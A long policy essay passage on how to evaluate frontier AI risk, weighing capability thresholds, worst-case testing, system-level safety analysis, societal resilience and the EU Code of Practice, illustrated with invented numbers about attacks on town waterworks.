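Koessler and colleagues start from the risk threshold, a limit on how likely and how severe a harm may be, rather than from capability. Under American aviation rules, for example, the chance of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below one in a million is broadly acceptable. For AI, the threshold might be an increase of at most Y percentage points in the chance of criminals using a system to do X amount of economic damage.

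In most industries, companies estimate the risk of an activity, compare it with the limit, and add safety measures if the estimate is too high. Koessler and colleagues think estimates of AI risk are too unreliable to decide a release in this way. They would use them mainly at an earlier stage, to help choose the capability thresholds:

1. A company or, preferably, a regulator sets the risk threshold.
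2. Analysts draw up risk models, which trace the paths from a model's abilities to harm. A complete set is out of reach, so they begin with a few important scenarios.
3. They look for the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the limit, and for safeguards that would bring it back down.
4. That level becomes the capability threshold. Evaluators test new models against it, and a model that reaches it needs the safeguards.

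Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model may add at most 0.01 to the yearly chance of a successful attack on a town's water supply. Analysts estimate that a model which can explain known software flaws would add 0.002, and that one which can break into a pump controller without expert help would add 0.05. Safeguards that stop nine in ten attempts would reduce the second figure to 0.005. The ability to break into a pump controller then becomes the threshold, and a model that has it needs safeguards at least that good. Before each release, evaluators only have to find out whether the model can break into the controller, without estimating the yearly chance of an attack again.

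American nuclear regulators similarly use safety goals to set general requirements for power plants. The method also lets people argue about the uncertain estimate while they are writing the rule, before a model is finished and money depends on the answer. Koessler and colleagues hope that limits set in advance will keep companies from deciding afterwards that whatever risk they found is acceptable.

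They would let the estimates inform these decisions but not determine them. A company might estimate that one of its capability thresholds allows too much risk and still leave the threshold unchanged, because the capability has large benefits or because there are good reasons to distrust the estimate. This exception is generous to a company judging its own product, but it follows from their view that the estimates are weak. Their case for relying on capability tests is provisional, because they would give risk thresholds a more direct role if the estimates improved.

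### How the thresholds have worked since

Developers adopted the thresholds more readily than the reasoning that should support them. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that they still mostly express acceptable risk through capability thresholds, although researchers have proposed ways to connect these to numerical risk levels and detailed scenarios. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises one developer for not explaining in enough detail why its chosen safeguards would keep the remaining risk within its tolerance. Without that explanation, which is the third step above, nobody can tell whether a threshold is in the right place.

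The tests have also been less decisive than their supporters hoped. Anthropic found its capability levels "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". In biology, its models now pass most of the quick tests, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing those tests doesn't establish that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long trial in a real laboratory, but the results were still ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the AI research threshold then in force, but said that ruling it out required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

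A threshold can also discourage a company from finding that a model has reached it. Under Anthropic's earlier policy, reaching the higher levels would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause, and Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, list this incentive among the company's own reasons for rewriting the policy. Its other reason was that a company that stopped alone would fall behind less careful competitors. The new policy drops the implied commitment to pause and presents some of the strongest measures as recommendations for the whole industry. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to prefer it to a promise the company would not keep. They note that eleven other companies adopted similar frameworks, and that these became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU. Williams and Freund work at the Centre for the Governance of AI, where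 Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung wrote their paper, and they received comments on their draft from Anderljung, though the views are their own.

Anthropic kept to its thresholds while it could afford the safeguards they required, then changed the policy when the next set looked very expensive. An evaluation of a model's surroundings would have run into the same problem, probably sooner, because its results would have been easier to dispute.

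In November 2026, Anthropic declared that it had reached its threshold for AI research. It based the decision on "what we expect from future models" and the overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models, according to a securities filing quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). In the system card for Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, Anthropic had concluded with some uncertainty that the model did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because Anthropic's definition covers expected as well as observed progress. But the declaration is a forecast about a company, so an outside group could not reproduce it by testing a model.

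### Testing for the most vulnerable town

An evaluator who wants to avoid studying every setting can assume the most vulnerable plausible one. Let L(a, s) be the expected loss from a model with ability a in setting s, and let s* be the worst plausible setting. Then

L(a, s) ≤ L(a, s*) for every plausible setting s

and a model that is acceptable in s* is acceptable everywhere. The evaluator fixes everything about the surroundings at its worst, so the only thing left to measure is the model's ability.

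In the example of the two towns, the worst setting is town B, which has its controls on the internet and no second reservoir. The evaluator assumes that somebody wants to attack it, builds a copy of its control system, and has people of modest skill try to stop the pumps with the model's help. If they keep failing after serious attempts, the evaluator doesn't need to study town A, where the same attack would be harder and do less damage.

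Some existing practice comes close to evaluating the model alone. Anthropic runs biology tests on models without safeguards, which assumes the worst case for the deployed system. Koessler and colleagues observed in 2024 that developers mostly asked whether a capability could cause large-scale harm, not how likely it was to. They warned that this approach can make thresholds too restrictive, because attackers may have no access to the model or society may strengthen its defences.

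Judging every town by the most vulnerable one can deny the model to towns where its risk is acceptable. Suppose a regulator allows an expected loss of €60,000 per town per year. At a yearly attack chance of 0.1, town B's expected loss is €600,000, ten times the limit, while town A's is €5,000. The developer would have to prevent nine-tenths of the attacks or withhold the model. If the country has 99 towns like A and one like B, its total expected loss is about €1.1 million a year, but an official who treated every town as town B would estimate €60 million. All 100 towns would then go without the model, mainly because of town B's waterworks.

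An evaluator who assumed the worst about both the reservoir and the controls also couldn't tell town B's council which to improve if it had money for only one project. If a second reservoir cut the average damage there to €0.5 million, as in town A, the expected loss would fall to €30,000, which is within the limit. If the town instead reduced its exposure to town A's level, the expected loss would fall only to €100,000, which is still too high.

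The method also needs a setting that is worst in every respect. Town B fits because the example has only two towns. In a real country, one town might have poor network security and good hospitals, and another the reverse, so the evaluator would have to test several bad cases or combine them into an imaginary town worse than any real one. The setting must also be plausible, because if evaluators allow any weakness they can imagine, hardly any capable model will pass.

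Assuming the worst-case setting exaggerates some dangers more than others. A failed water supply mostly hurts the town that depends on it, but an infectious disease that starts in the least prepared place can spread to the rest. The worst-case method therefore suits engineered pandemics better than attacks on local utilities.

### Where a safety measure works best

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, argue that safety depends largely on the context in which people use a model. One can accept much of this and still reply that safety is sometimes a model property, because some safety measures work best in the model, and others in the product built around it or in the place where people use it. On this view, a general rule against either kind of measure is unhelpful, and people have to judge each danger separately.

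Help with designing a dangerous virus is a good candidate for blocking at or near the model. Few people need such help for legitimate work, and an attacker would do the rest in private, where others have little chance to intervene. If the model can't give the help, or a classifier blocks it, the defence works in every country at once. The water utility, by contrast, can remove its old connection, which also protects the town from attackers who use another company's model or no model at all.

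This is a good reply to anyone who thinks testing models is pointless, but it doesn't show that evaluators should test only the model. Someone still has to compare the possible measures to find out which works best, and in the second case that means examining the utility.

### The assumptions inside a threshold

The main objection to assessing a model's surroundings is that the thresholds already reflect them. A capability is dangerous only if somebody could use it to do harm that others would fail to prevent, so whoever sets the threshold has to assume something about those people. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which Anthropic still listed as current on 2 December, contains many such assumptions in its "Capability or usage threshold" column.

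For CB-2, its threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic assumes that the attackers have millions of dollars but lack specialists, of whom there are perhaps hundreds in the world. The weapons must be able to do damage comparable to COVID-19 or worse, and that damage depends on vaccines and hospitals as well as on the weapon. The threshold for misaligned AI depends even more on a model's surroundings, because it applies to systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets. The same model could be below the threshold in a company that uses it to draft letters and above it in one that lets it help train its successor.

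If these facts change, a threshold can become wrong even though the model is the same. Evaluators who test only the model would not notice.

The best defence of keeping evaluations on the model is to admit that a safety threshold depends on the model's surroundings, but to separate setting the threshold from testing against it. An engineer who tests a steel beam doesn't count the lorries that will cross the bridge, because the people who wrote the load standard have already estimated the traffic. Similarly, a developer could test only the model, as long as somebody has written down the assumptions about its surroundings and checks them from time to time.

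*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) proposes a procedure that would suit this. Regulators would require developers to publish and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations, and outside experts would review the justifications. The paper mostly lists assumptions about the tests, for example that the evaluators have thought of every route to harm, that failure at a test task means failure at the dangerous one, and that the evaluators have brought out everything the model can do. A developer could add assumptions about the surroundings, such as "most water utilities can run their pumps by hand", with a date for checking each one again. Anthropic has done part of this in the notes to its policy. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, also sets out the company's argument on misaligned models as a series of claims, one of which is that the company's threat modelling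 is sufficient.

Anyone who defends narrow tests in this way also has to accept that development should halt when a developer can't adequately justify its assumptions. Otherwise, listing the assumptions is only a formality. Barnett and Thiergart call for such a halt, and they think that many of the existing assumptions can't be justified at present. Somebody also has to find out whether the utilities can run their pumps by hand. A developer is badly placed to do so, since governments hold much of the information about society's weak points.

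## The case for including the surroundings in the evaluation

A developer that lists its assumptions about utilities and hospitals acknowledges that these institutions affect how dangerous its model is. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, go further. They think that for most kinds of misuse, asking whether a model is safe makes sense only if the question specifies where and how people will use the model.

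### The context a model lacks

Their argument in *AI safety is not a model property* is easiest to follow with phishing emails. Such an email might tell an employee that a deadline is near and ask her to open an attachment. An honest colleague could send the same words, and only the attachment makes them malicious. The argument then runs roughly like this:

1. Whether an output does harm often depends on how somebody uses it.
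2. The model often has no information about that use, and an attacker can withhold it.
3. The model can therefore prevent the misuse only by refusing every request of that kind, including the harmless ones.
4. For something as ordinary as email, that would cost far too much, so most defences against misuse have to be outside the model.

The outside defences against phishing are email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses, which also work against emails that people write. Narayanan and Kapoor reason in the same way about disinformation. They cite research finding that true but misleading information on social media increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false information did. A propagandist could ask a scrupulously honest model for accurate news summaries and add the misleading framing himself.

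In biology, it is less clear that a model must refuse either every request or none. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a bioterrorist's hardest tasks are obtaining materials, growing cells and spreading the pathogen, and that most of the bioterrorist's questions would be about biology in general. But some requests make the user's purpose clear, such as a request for DNA fragments that get past a supplier's screening, and a developer can block these without refusing to help with all bioengineering.

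Developers can also add safeguards outside the model. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a company hosting its own model can review the hundreds of requests an account has made, which they consider far easier than building safety into the model. That defence is still part of the deployed system, so their argument doesn't by itself show that evaluations should extend to the water utility.

They allow a few exceptions where the output is harmful whatever anyone does with it, such as sexual images of children and copyrighted text that the model has memorised. They originally included intimate images made without the subject's consent, but withdrew the example when a reader pointed out that a model can't determine whether the person consented. They think a developer could still reasonably make a model refuse to generate any nude images, but not make it refuse to write any emails. They also say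 that their argument applies less strongly to bias and accidents, and that it makes sense to study models when the worry is bad legal or medical advice. With these exceptions, their position is fairly close to the case-by-case view that Cullen defended in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024).

Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion is about where to put defences, but it also affects evaluations of marginal risk, the extra risk that a release adds to what people can already do with existing models and other tools. Suppose a criminal writes 1,000 phishing emails a week and a company's filter stops 98% of them, so 20 get through. With a model's help, he writes 5,000 and 100 get through. If the company buys a filter that stops 99.6%, the number falls back to 20. An evaluator who tested only the model could measure the fivefold increase in emails but not how many get through, because that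 also depends on the filter.

They would also change the purpose of red teaming. Since people can misuse any model, they want red teams to find out what attackers will soon be able to do, so that others can prepare. They think outsiders should lead this work, because a developer has a reason not to build the best possible hacking system from its own model. If it did, it might learn that it was selling something dangerous and had no way to prevent the misuse.

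In the essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that giving models more context would create security risks. A model with access to a user's personal information might judge the user's intentions better, but it would also have more to leak. That access would also break a basic rule of computer security, that each part of a system should have only the access it needs. They accept that training models to refuse has reduced harmful and biased outputs and deters casual attackers.

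*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (May 2026) argues that limits on access to dangerous capabilities gain at most a few months, and that the urgent task is to make society more resilient. It also concedes that AI might give attackers the advantage for a time, that poorly defended schools, hospitals and power grids would be at real risk, and that restricting access to the most advanced systems might help in the short run.

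### A remark about stress becomes a formal report

Narayanan and Kapoor mostly discuss people who intend harm. Neumann and Singh describe how harm can also arise unintentionally, through what they call a cascade. The components of an AI system, such as models, databases and filters, affect one another through their inputs and outputs, and these effects add up. One component may amplify, weaken or cancel the effects of another.

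In the main example, an employee tells his company's mental health chatbot that he is feeling overwhelmed. A database supplies his recent messages about deadlines and late-night work. An outside AI service checks for signs of a mental health crisis and returns a positive result, so a crisis plan goes to the company's server. An open-weight model then uses the plan to write a therapeutic reply. The employee's passing remark about stress has become a high-priority case with a formal report on file at the company.

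None of the components necessarily failed. The database found relevant messages, and the model wrote a suitable reply to the plan it received. The service that checked for a crisis was wrong about this employee, but it may still have been as accurate as its makers promised. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it detects 95% of real crises and wrongly flags 5% of other messages, and that 100 of every 10,000 messages come from someone in crisis. It will flag 95 of those and 495 of the rest, so more than four in five alarms will be false. That is probably acceptable if an alarm only adds a helpline number to the reply, but if each alarm puts a formal report on file, the same service will produce 495 mistaken reports.

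The makers of the crisis service may not know what a positive result triggers, and the developer of the model may not know that the company uses it. A developer who tested the model alone would probably find only that it writes kind replies. Neumann and Singh think publishing the model's weights would help auditors only partly, because other companies' software around the model could remain hidden. They expect AI agents to make the problem worse, since an agent may choose its tools as it works and assemble a different chain each time.

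Neumann and Singh want audits of the cascade to complement model evaluations. They suggest tracing how data changes as it passes between components, but warn that too much openness about safety instructions could help people write jailbreaks. Their chatbot is a conceptual example that shows how such a harm could arise, but they don't measure how often remarks become reports.

Much of the cascade also occurs within the deployed system. An auditor could trace it as far as the employee, which roughly corresponds to the human interaction layer in Weidinger and colleagues' scheme. The auditor would need a wider study to learn whether the report damaged his career, or whether his colleagues stopped telling anyone when they were unwell.

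### When every part works as specified

Engineers knew about accidents of this kind long before chatbots existed. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2016), Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, describes the loss of the Mars Polar Lander. The lander's legs produced false signals when they unfolded during the descent, which was expected. The software took the signals to mean that the spacecraft had landed and, as its specification required, shut down the engines. The spacecraft crashed even though the legs and the software had both met their requirements.

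Leveson calls this a component interaction accident. Making each part more reliable would not have prevented it, because no part had failed. She therefore distinguishes reliability, the probability that something meets its requirements, from safety, the absence of accidents. For example, a chemical plant can reliably produce its chemicals while poisoning the neighbourhood.

The setting also affects what counts as dangerous. An engineer who studies an automatic door on its own will worry that it might close on someone. If the door is in a building that catches fire, it may also trap people inside. Leveson argues that nobody can find such dangers by looking only at how individual components behave.

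In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) describe how Boeing argued to regulators that a new subsystem in its 737 MAX-8 had performed well in a military tanker, and that this was enough evidence. The subsystem differed in important ways in the MAX-8, but pilots did not learn of the differences, and a series of fatal accidents followed. An AI developer would make a similar mistake if it assumed that a model that worked safely in its own chat service would also work safely in a hospital's software.

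Kroll and colleagues regard good scores on safety or alignment benchmarks as properties of a component. They consider such scores necessary but not enough to establish that the whole system is safe. Safeguards such as filters, identity checks and monitoring are also components. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), which applies a procedure based on Leveson's work, warns that these safeguards may interact in ways an analyst would miss by studying each one separately.

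Dobbe (2022) describes two cases from government in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*. In the first, police use a model to predict crime. Its developers can adjust the predictions to meet some measure of fairness, but officers still decide whom to arrest, and may arrest more people in neighbourhoods they already patrol heavily. If the developers then retrain the model on those arrests, the bias returns. In the second, the Dutch authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of childcare benefit fraud after using a system that classified them by risk. Many fell deeply into debt and had to sell their homes.

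The police case fits Leveson's theory well. The Dutch case fits it less well, because the algorithms discriminated by ethnicity and income, and an evaluator could have found at least part of that by testing them. But such a test would not have shown what an accusation did to a family, which is why Dobbe thinks the designers should have studied how a wrong classification would affect people's finances and health.

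In a later policy brief, *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, Dobbe (2025) calls "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron, arguing that people can design safety only into a system, not into a model alone. That is too strong if it means that testing a model can't reveal anything about safety. A model that can't help anyone make a virus is safer in that respect, whatever system it is part of. Leveson's examples also come mostly from machines whose parts have written requirements, whereas nobody has a complete specification of what a language model should do. It is therefore often hard to tell whether the model failed or worked as specified but interacted badly with something else.

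### When restricting models works less well

In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) give a different reason for studying the surroundings. They accept that developers and governments can reduce risk by restricting models, but expect this to work less well as the technology gets cheaper and spreads. Training GPT-3, an early large language model, cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in 2020. Two years later, another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. Twenty-nine organisations had trained 56 models with more computation than GPT-3 by 2024.

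As the number of developers grows, so does the chance that some will release models without safeguards. People who have a model's weights can often remove the safeguards cheaply, and thieves may steal secret weights. Restrictions also have drawbacks. Preventing a model from answering questions about virology may hinder a terrorist, but it may also hinder students and scientists who want to fight disease.

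Developments since then mostly support the premise. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* (Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, 2026) reports that the British government assessed AI's cyber capabilities to be doubling every four months, and that Chinese models were an estimated seven months behind American ones. If a water utility needs two years to replace its control system, restrictions on American models alone won't protect it for long enough.

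Bernardi and colleagues therefore call for societal adaptation, or reducing the harm expected from a given capability once it has spread to a given extent. They compare this to the way societies adapt to climate change as well as cutting emissions. Their framework follows a chain of five stages, with a type of intervention just before each one. The example below applies it to a criminal who uses AI to write phishing emails to an arms manufacturer's staff.

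| Stage | What happens | Intervention | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | A company builds a model that can write the emails | Development | Make the model harder to jailbreak |
| Diffusion | Criminals get access to it | Diffusion | Release it gradually and remove abusive customers |
| Use | A criminal writes the emails | Avoidance | Make it harder to find staff names and contact details |
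| Initial harm | He gets into the company's files | Defence | Train staff, and let very few of them open sensitive files |
| Impact | He sells a weapon design to a foreign state | Remedy | Keep some false documents on the server |

Model evaluations mostly inform the first two interventions. To choose among the other three, officials need to know how exposed the company or the town is. In the earlier example, town B's expected loss was €600,000 a year. If models spread and the yearly chance of an attack doubles to 0.2, the expected loss doubles to €1.2 million. But if the town also cuts its exposure from 0.6 to 0.1 by taking its controls off the internet, the expected loss falls to €200,000, which is lower than it was before the chance of an attack doubled.

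However, adaptation may be too slow. Bernardi and colleagues point out that society took decades to reduce smoking after its dangers were widely understood, and they concede that AI may create problems faster than institutions can deal with them. They present their measures as illustrations and make no claims about how effective the measures would be. They also recommend evaluating models before release. Anderljung, the paper's senior author, also wrote the paper with Koessler and Schuett that recommends relying mainly on capability tests for release decisions. The two positions are compatible because a company can use capability tests to decide whether to release a model, while others use the same results to prepare for what comes next.

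### Where the study would stop

A failure in a town can spread a long way. When the pumps stop, the hospital moves its patients and the schools close, so a nurse at another hospital stays home with her children. If evaluators have to assess a model's surroundings too, a sceptic can reasonably ask whether their work would ever end.

Leveson admits that an analyst can draw a system's boundary anywhere, but she recommends including the conditions that the designer can partly control. For the designer of a chemical plant, this leaves out the wind, where people live and how well the town has prepared for a leak, although the designer must still give officials the information they need to prepare. For an AI developer, her rule would draw the boundary around the deployed system, which is close to what defenders of narrow evaluations want. But Leveson adds that somebody should also analyse the larger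 system, because the cheapest way to control a danger may be there.

An evaluator who includes the surroundings could begin with a short list of losses. Kroll and colleagues describe system safety as including as much of a system as analysts need to assess how it could reach the losses they have defined. Bernardi and colleagues similarly advise choosing one use, harm or impact and working out the other steps from there. An evaluator might list "a town has no running water for a week" and leave out job losses. Leveson says that even the most complex system seldom has more than a dozen high-level hazards.

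The evaluator could then stop when further detail would not change the decision. Let C be the expected loss counted so far, U the most that the uncounted consequences could add, and T the limit that a regulator allows. The evaluator can stop as soon as

C > T or C + U ≤ T

because in the first case the loss is already too high, and in the second it can't become so. With the earlier limit of €60,000 per town per year, the water utility's own losses in town B already come to €60,000. Any secondary damage at all puts the town over the limit, so the evaluator can stop after confirming that the hospital would have to move its patients. In town A, the utility's own losses are only €4,000 a year and the yearly chance of a successful attack is 0.01. Secondary damage would have to exceed €5.6 million per attack to matter. Since town A has a second reservoir, the evaluator could probably rule that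 out without tracing every closed school.

An evaluator can also avoid listing every cause. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, note that a shipping company can provide lifeboats without predicting every way a ship might sink. Likewise, an evaluator can check how long a hospital's generator would run without knowing whether a storm or an AI-assisted attack would cut the power. Einarsson and Rausand's rule still applies to the period studied, which can end when the system reaches a new stable state.

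People who want wider evaluations should find these rules acceptable, since most of the rules come from their own work. The rules work less well when nobody can set a credible upper limit on the remaining harm, as with an engineered pandemic or a lasting loss of trust in elections. The evaluator would then have to stop when time or money ran out and report which consequences remained unexamined.

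### When small increases add up

A wider evaluation could also make it easier to release a dangerous model. If attackers already have similar tools, or if the defences outside the model are good, the model's marginal risk is low and the developer can say that the release changes little. The next developer can then say the same by comparing its model with the first.

Suppose a regulator allows any release that adds no more than 0.02 to the yearly chance of an attack on town B. Ten releases that each add 0.01 would all pass, and together they would raise the chance from 0.1 to 0.2 and the expected loss from €600,000 to €1.2 million. The regulator could prevent this by measuring every release against the same starting year and limiting the total increase to 0.02. The third release would then fail.

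Defences can also weaken, or attackers can overtake them. In their 2024 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor reported that using open models to automate the search for software flaws added little cybersecurity risk. Their warning about hospitals and power grids came two years later, after models had improved, so the two judgements don't conflict. They do suggest that a finding of low marginal risk should have an expiry date. Evaluators should also count only defences that somebody has checked, not ones that a utility plans to install.

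A fixed starting year also creates a problem, because the developer of the third model could fairly object that the first two are already in use and that withholding a similar one would protect hardly anybody. Marginal risk is the right measure for deciding whether withholding that model would help, but town B's council needs the total risk to decide how much to spend on its waterworks. An evaluator who reported only the marginal risk could leave the council thinking that nothing had changed.

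## The case for dividing the work between developers and public bodies

Town B's own engineers can find out how exposed its waterworks are without waiting for an AI company, and the hospital knows how long it could manage without running water. People who want to divide the work agree with Leveson, Narayanan and Kapoor that somebody has to study a model's surroundings, and with Koessler and colleagues that a developer is badly placed to do it. Because operators know their own services, they propose that whoever runs a service should assess it, and that the findings should then influence decisions about models.

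Different parties could estimate the three factors behind the two towns' expected losses. A developer can estimate how much its model changes the chance of an attack. The water utility knows most about the exposure. The damage depends on the hospital, the schools and the emergency services, so the town or county has to estimate it. Since nobody holds all three figures, somebody also has to collect and multiply them.

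The two parts of the work overlap somewhat. A more capable model may find the one old connection that town A forgot about, which changes the town's exposure as well as the chance of an attack. The developer therefore has to tell the utility what kind of attack to expect. Leveson's designer of a chemical plant has a similar duty to local officials.

Public bodies would also have to report back to developers. If officials learn that many towns couldn't withstand an attack that a new model makes easy, they should tell the developer before the release, and the developer might have to add safeguards or wait. Otherwise, dividing the work would only mean that everyone looks after themselves.

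### Resilience as another layer of defence

The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), reviews the evidence on advanced AI for governments, with advice from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. Its section on societal resilience presents resilience as part of defence in depth, which means layering several protections so that no single failure is decisive. Developers' tests and safeguards are some of the layers, and society's ability to withstand a shock is another.

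Bengio and colleagues sort the measures by what they do. These are some of their examples:

| Purpose | Against cyberattacks | Against biological attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Resist | Stronger log-ins, regular searches for weak points | Screening of DNA orders and of the people who place them |
| Absorb | Networks split into sections, with backup equipment for vital services | Early detection, contact tracing, quarantine |
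| Recover | Offline copies from which to rebuild systems | Stockpiles of vaccines, antibiotics and equipment |
| Adapt | Incentives for better security, incident reporting | Stronger international rules on biosecurity |

The measures for absorbing a shock and recovering from it make up what emergency planners call coping capacity. The measures for adapting are part of adaptive capacity, the longer-term ability to plan for a danger and reduce it. An AI developer could contribute to some of these measures, for example by reporting incidents, but network operators, DNA manufacturers, hospitals and governments would have to do most of the work. This is a good reason to think the developer shouldn't be the main assessor.

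The claim that the measures work against AI risks has much less support. Bengio and colleagues found little concrete evidence either way, and the examples in their table come from dangers that did not involve AI. Research on disasters, climate and health suggests that such measures can reduce vulnerability and help recovery, but the results depend on people's location, language and wealth, so a county can't assume that a plan copied from another will work.

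Funding for resilience has also been uneven so far. The UK's AI Security Institute offered grants of up to £200,000 each, and at most £4 million in total, for protecting societal systems. The OpenAI Foundation pledged $25 billion to a group of causes, only one of which was AI resilience. By comparison, private investors put $33.9 billion into generative AI in 2024. Bengio and colleagues attribute the shortfall partly to incentives, because the benefits of resilience are spread over many people and developers bear only part of the losses if something goes wrong.

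*The International AI Safety Report* makes no policy recommendations, so it doesn't endorse any division of labour. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) comes a little closer to endorsing one. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including staff of AI companies and government institutes. The 2025 edition had sorted safety research into risk assessment, development and control. After a year of growing misuse and malfunctions, the contributors concluded that prevention was not enough and added societal resilience as a fourth area.

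The work might need dividing because a developer's model can find flaws in software, but the people who run the software have to install the repairs. The contributors report that new models had abruptly raised the number of flaws found in some critical software by more than 1,000%. They also found that responsibility for AI agents, which act on other systems as well as producing text, is spread across developers, the companies that deploy the agents, cloud providers and open-source projects, and that none of these can make agents safe alone.

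But the Singapore Consensus doesn't leave everything outside the model to public bodies. It lists the study of downstream effects under risk assessment and calls for real-world trials of how AI affects mental health, with a cautious, gradual release as in trials of new medicines. A developer is well placed to help with this work because it has the users and decides how fast to expand access, but it has no such advantage in assessing a waterworks. Each question should probably go to whoever has the information and can act on it, which will sometimes be the developer.

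### How Sweden divides the work

Swedish emergency planning shows what a divided assessment can look like. A 2006 act required every municipality and county council to analyse which extraordinary events could happen in its area and how they would affect its own services. Each had to write up the results as a risk and vulnerability analysis and use it in a plan for each new four-year term of office. County administrative boards, which represent the national government, drew on the municipal analyses for a picture of the whole county. National authorities analysed their own fields and used the results passed up from the lower levels. In 2022 the government grouped the main national authorities into sectors, one of which covers food and drinking water.

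The rule behind this, which Swedish officials call the responsibility principle, is that whoever is responsible for a service in normal times stays responsible for it in a crisis. If the pumps stop in a Swedish town, no special crisis agency takes over. The municipality still has to supply water, perhaps from tankers, and the regional health authority still has to treat its patients. The municipality should therefore study the pumps in advance, because it will have to cope without them.

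Hassel gives another reason for letting the responsible body do the analysis. The main purpose of the analysis is to support decisions about prevention and preparedness, but doing it can also reduce vulnerability, because the people who take part notice risks, think about their own work and get to know the colleagues they will need. A council would not get these benefits from a finished report sent by an AI company. Hassel also evaluated the municipal analyses and saw room for improvement, so the system's existence doesn't prove that it works well.

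Much of public bodies' existing emergency planning would carry over to AI without a new method. A municipality's plan for a week without running water applies whatever stops the pumps. But the municipality can't know whether a new model has made an attack on the pumps more likely, or whether several towns might now lose their water on the same day. A developer's findings about automated attacks could therefore change the plan, because enough tankers for one town may be too few for five.

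The comparison is weaker at the last step, where a national authority would pass information to a company deciding whether to release a model. A Swedish municipality, its county board and the national authorities all belong to one state, which can order them to share information. AI developers are outside that system, and most of those whose models Swedes use are in other countries, so somebody would have to create this last step.

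### How far the current rules reach

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI provides part of that link. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Code as a voluntary tool that helps developers comply with the AI Act, whose duties are binding. Bengio and colleagues list Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories.

The Code uses the Act's definition of systemic risk. The risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the companies that build on the model. The definition therefore covers harm to a model's surroundings, but only when the harm comes from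 an advanced capability. The risk from the mental health chatbot that turned a remark about stress into a formal report would probably not qualify, because an ordinary model could have written the chatbot's replies.

Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, set out what developers should do about such risks:

1. Gather information that doesn't depend on the model, for example from past incidents or interviews with experts and the public.
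2. Test the model.
3. Work out the paths by which the harm could come about.
4. Estimate its probability and severity.
5. Keep monitoring the model after release.

The Code's list of possible sources of risk includes the vulnerability of the environment a model may affect, the number of possible attackers, and the balance between attack and defence. The Code also mentions risks that set off chain reactions. A developer that follows it carefully would therefore have to consider the vulnerability of infrastructure such as waterworks.

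The measure on modelling requires developers to use up-to-date methods, build on their scenarios and take account of the information they have gathered. Severity depends on hospitals, emergency services and recovery, but a developer wouldn't have to think about them for long. The measure doesn't mention them, and the developer may express its severity estimate as a single word such as "moderate".

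The risk tiers that guide a release are narrower still. Developers must define them by the model's capabilities and may add risk estimates. They must consider the wider information when deciding whether a risk is acceptable, but they needn't build it into the tiers. This is close to what Koessler and colleagues recommended. One of them, Anderljung, was a vice-chair of a working group that drafted the Code.

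Signatories also promise to track serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office. An incident counts as resolved once the developer has taken corrective measures to repair the harm, if possible, and to assess and reduce the related risks. These measures cover the developer's response, but the Code's rules on modelling do not require signatories to find out how well the town would respond.

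The Code's few lines about information are more promising for a divided system. Developers must take account of relevant risk information that the AI Office sends them. They must describe whether, and by what process, input from governments affects their decisions to go ahead. In their report to the AI Office on each model, they must also state the foreseeable conditions under which their case for its safety would no longer hold. One such condition could be that most water utilities lose the ability to run their pumps by hand. A national authority that discovered this would have a reason to contact the AI Office, and the developer would have to reconsider its case. But the Code does not oblige national authorities to check the pumps, because only developers sign it.

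Two American developers gave outside evaluators greater access. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six people from METR now had much the same access as its own employees. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* reported agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

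Assessors with this kind of access can examine the company as well as the model, but not the people its products might harm. Similarly, an examiner who works inside one bank doesn't find out whether its failure would bring down others. Financial regulators have other staff to assess that risk, but AI so far has no obvious equivalent.

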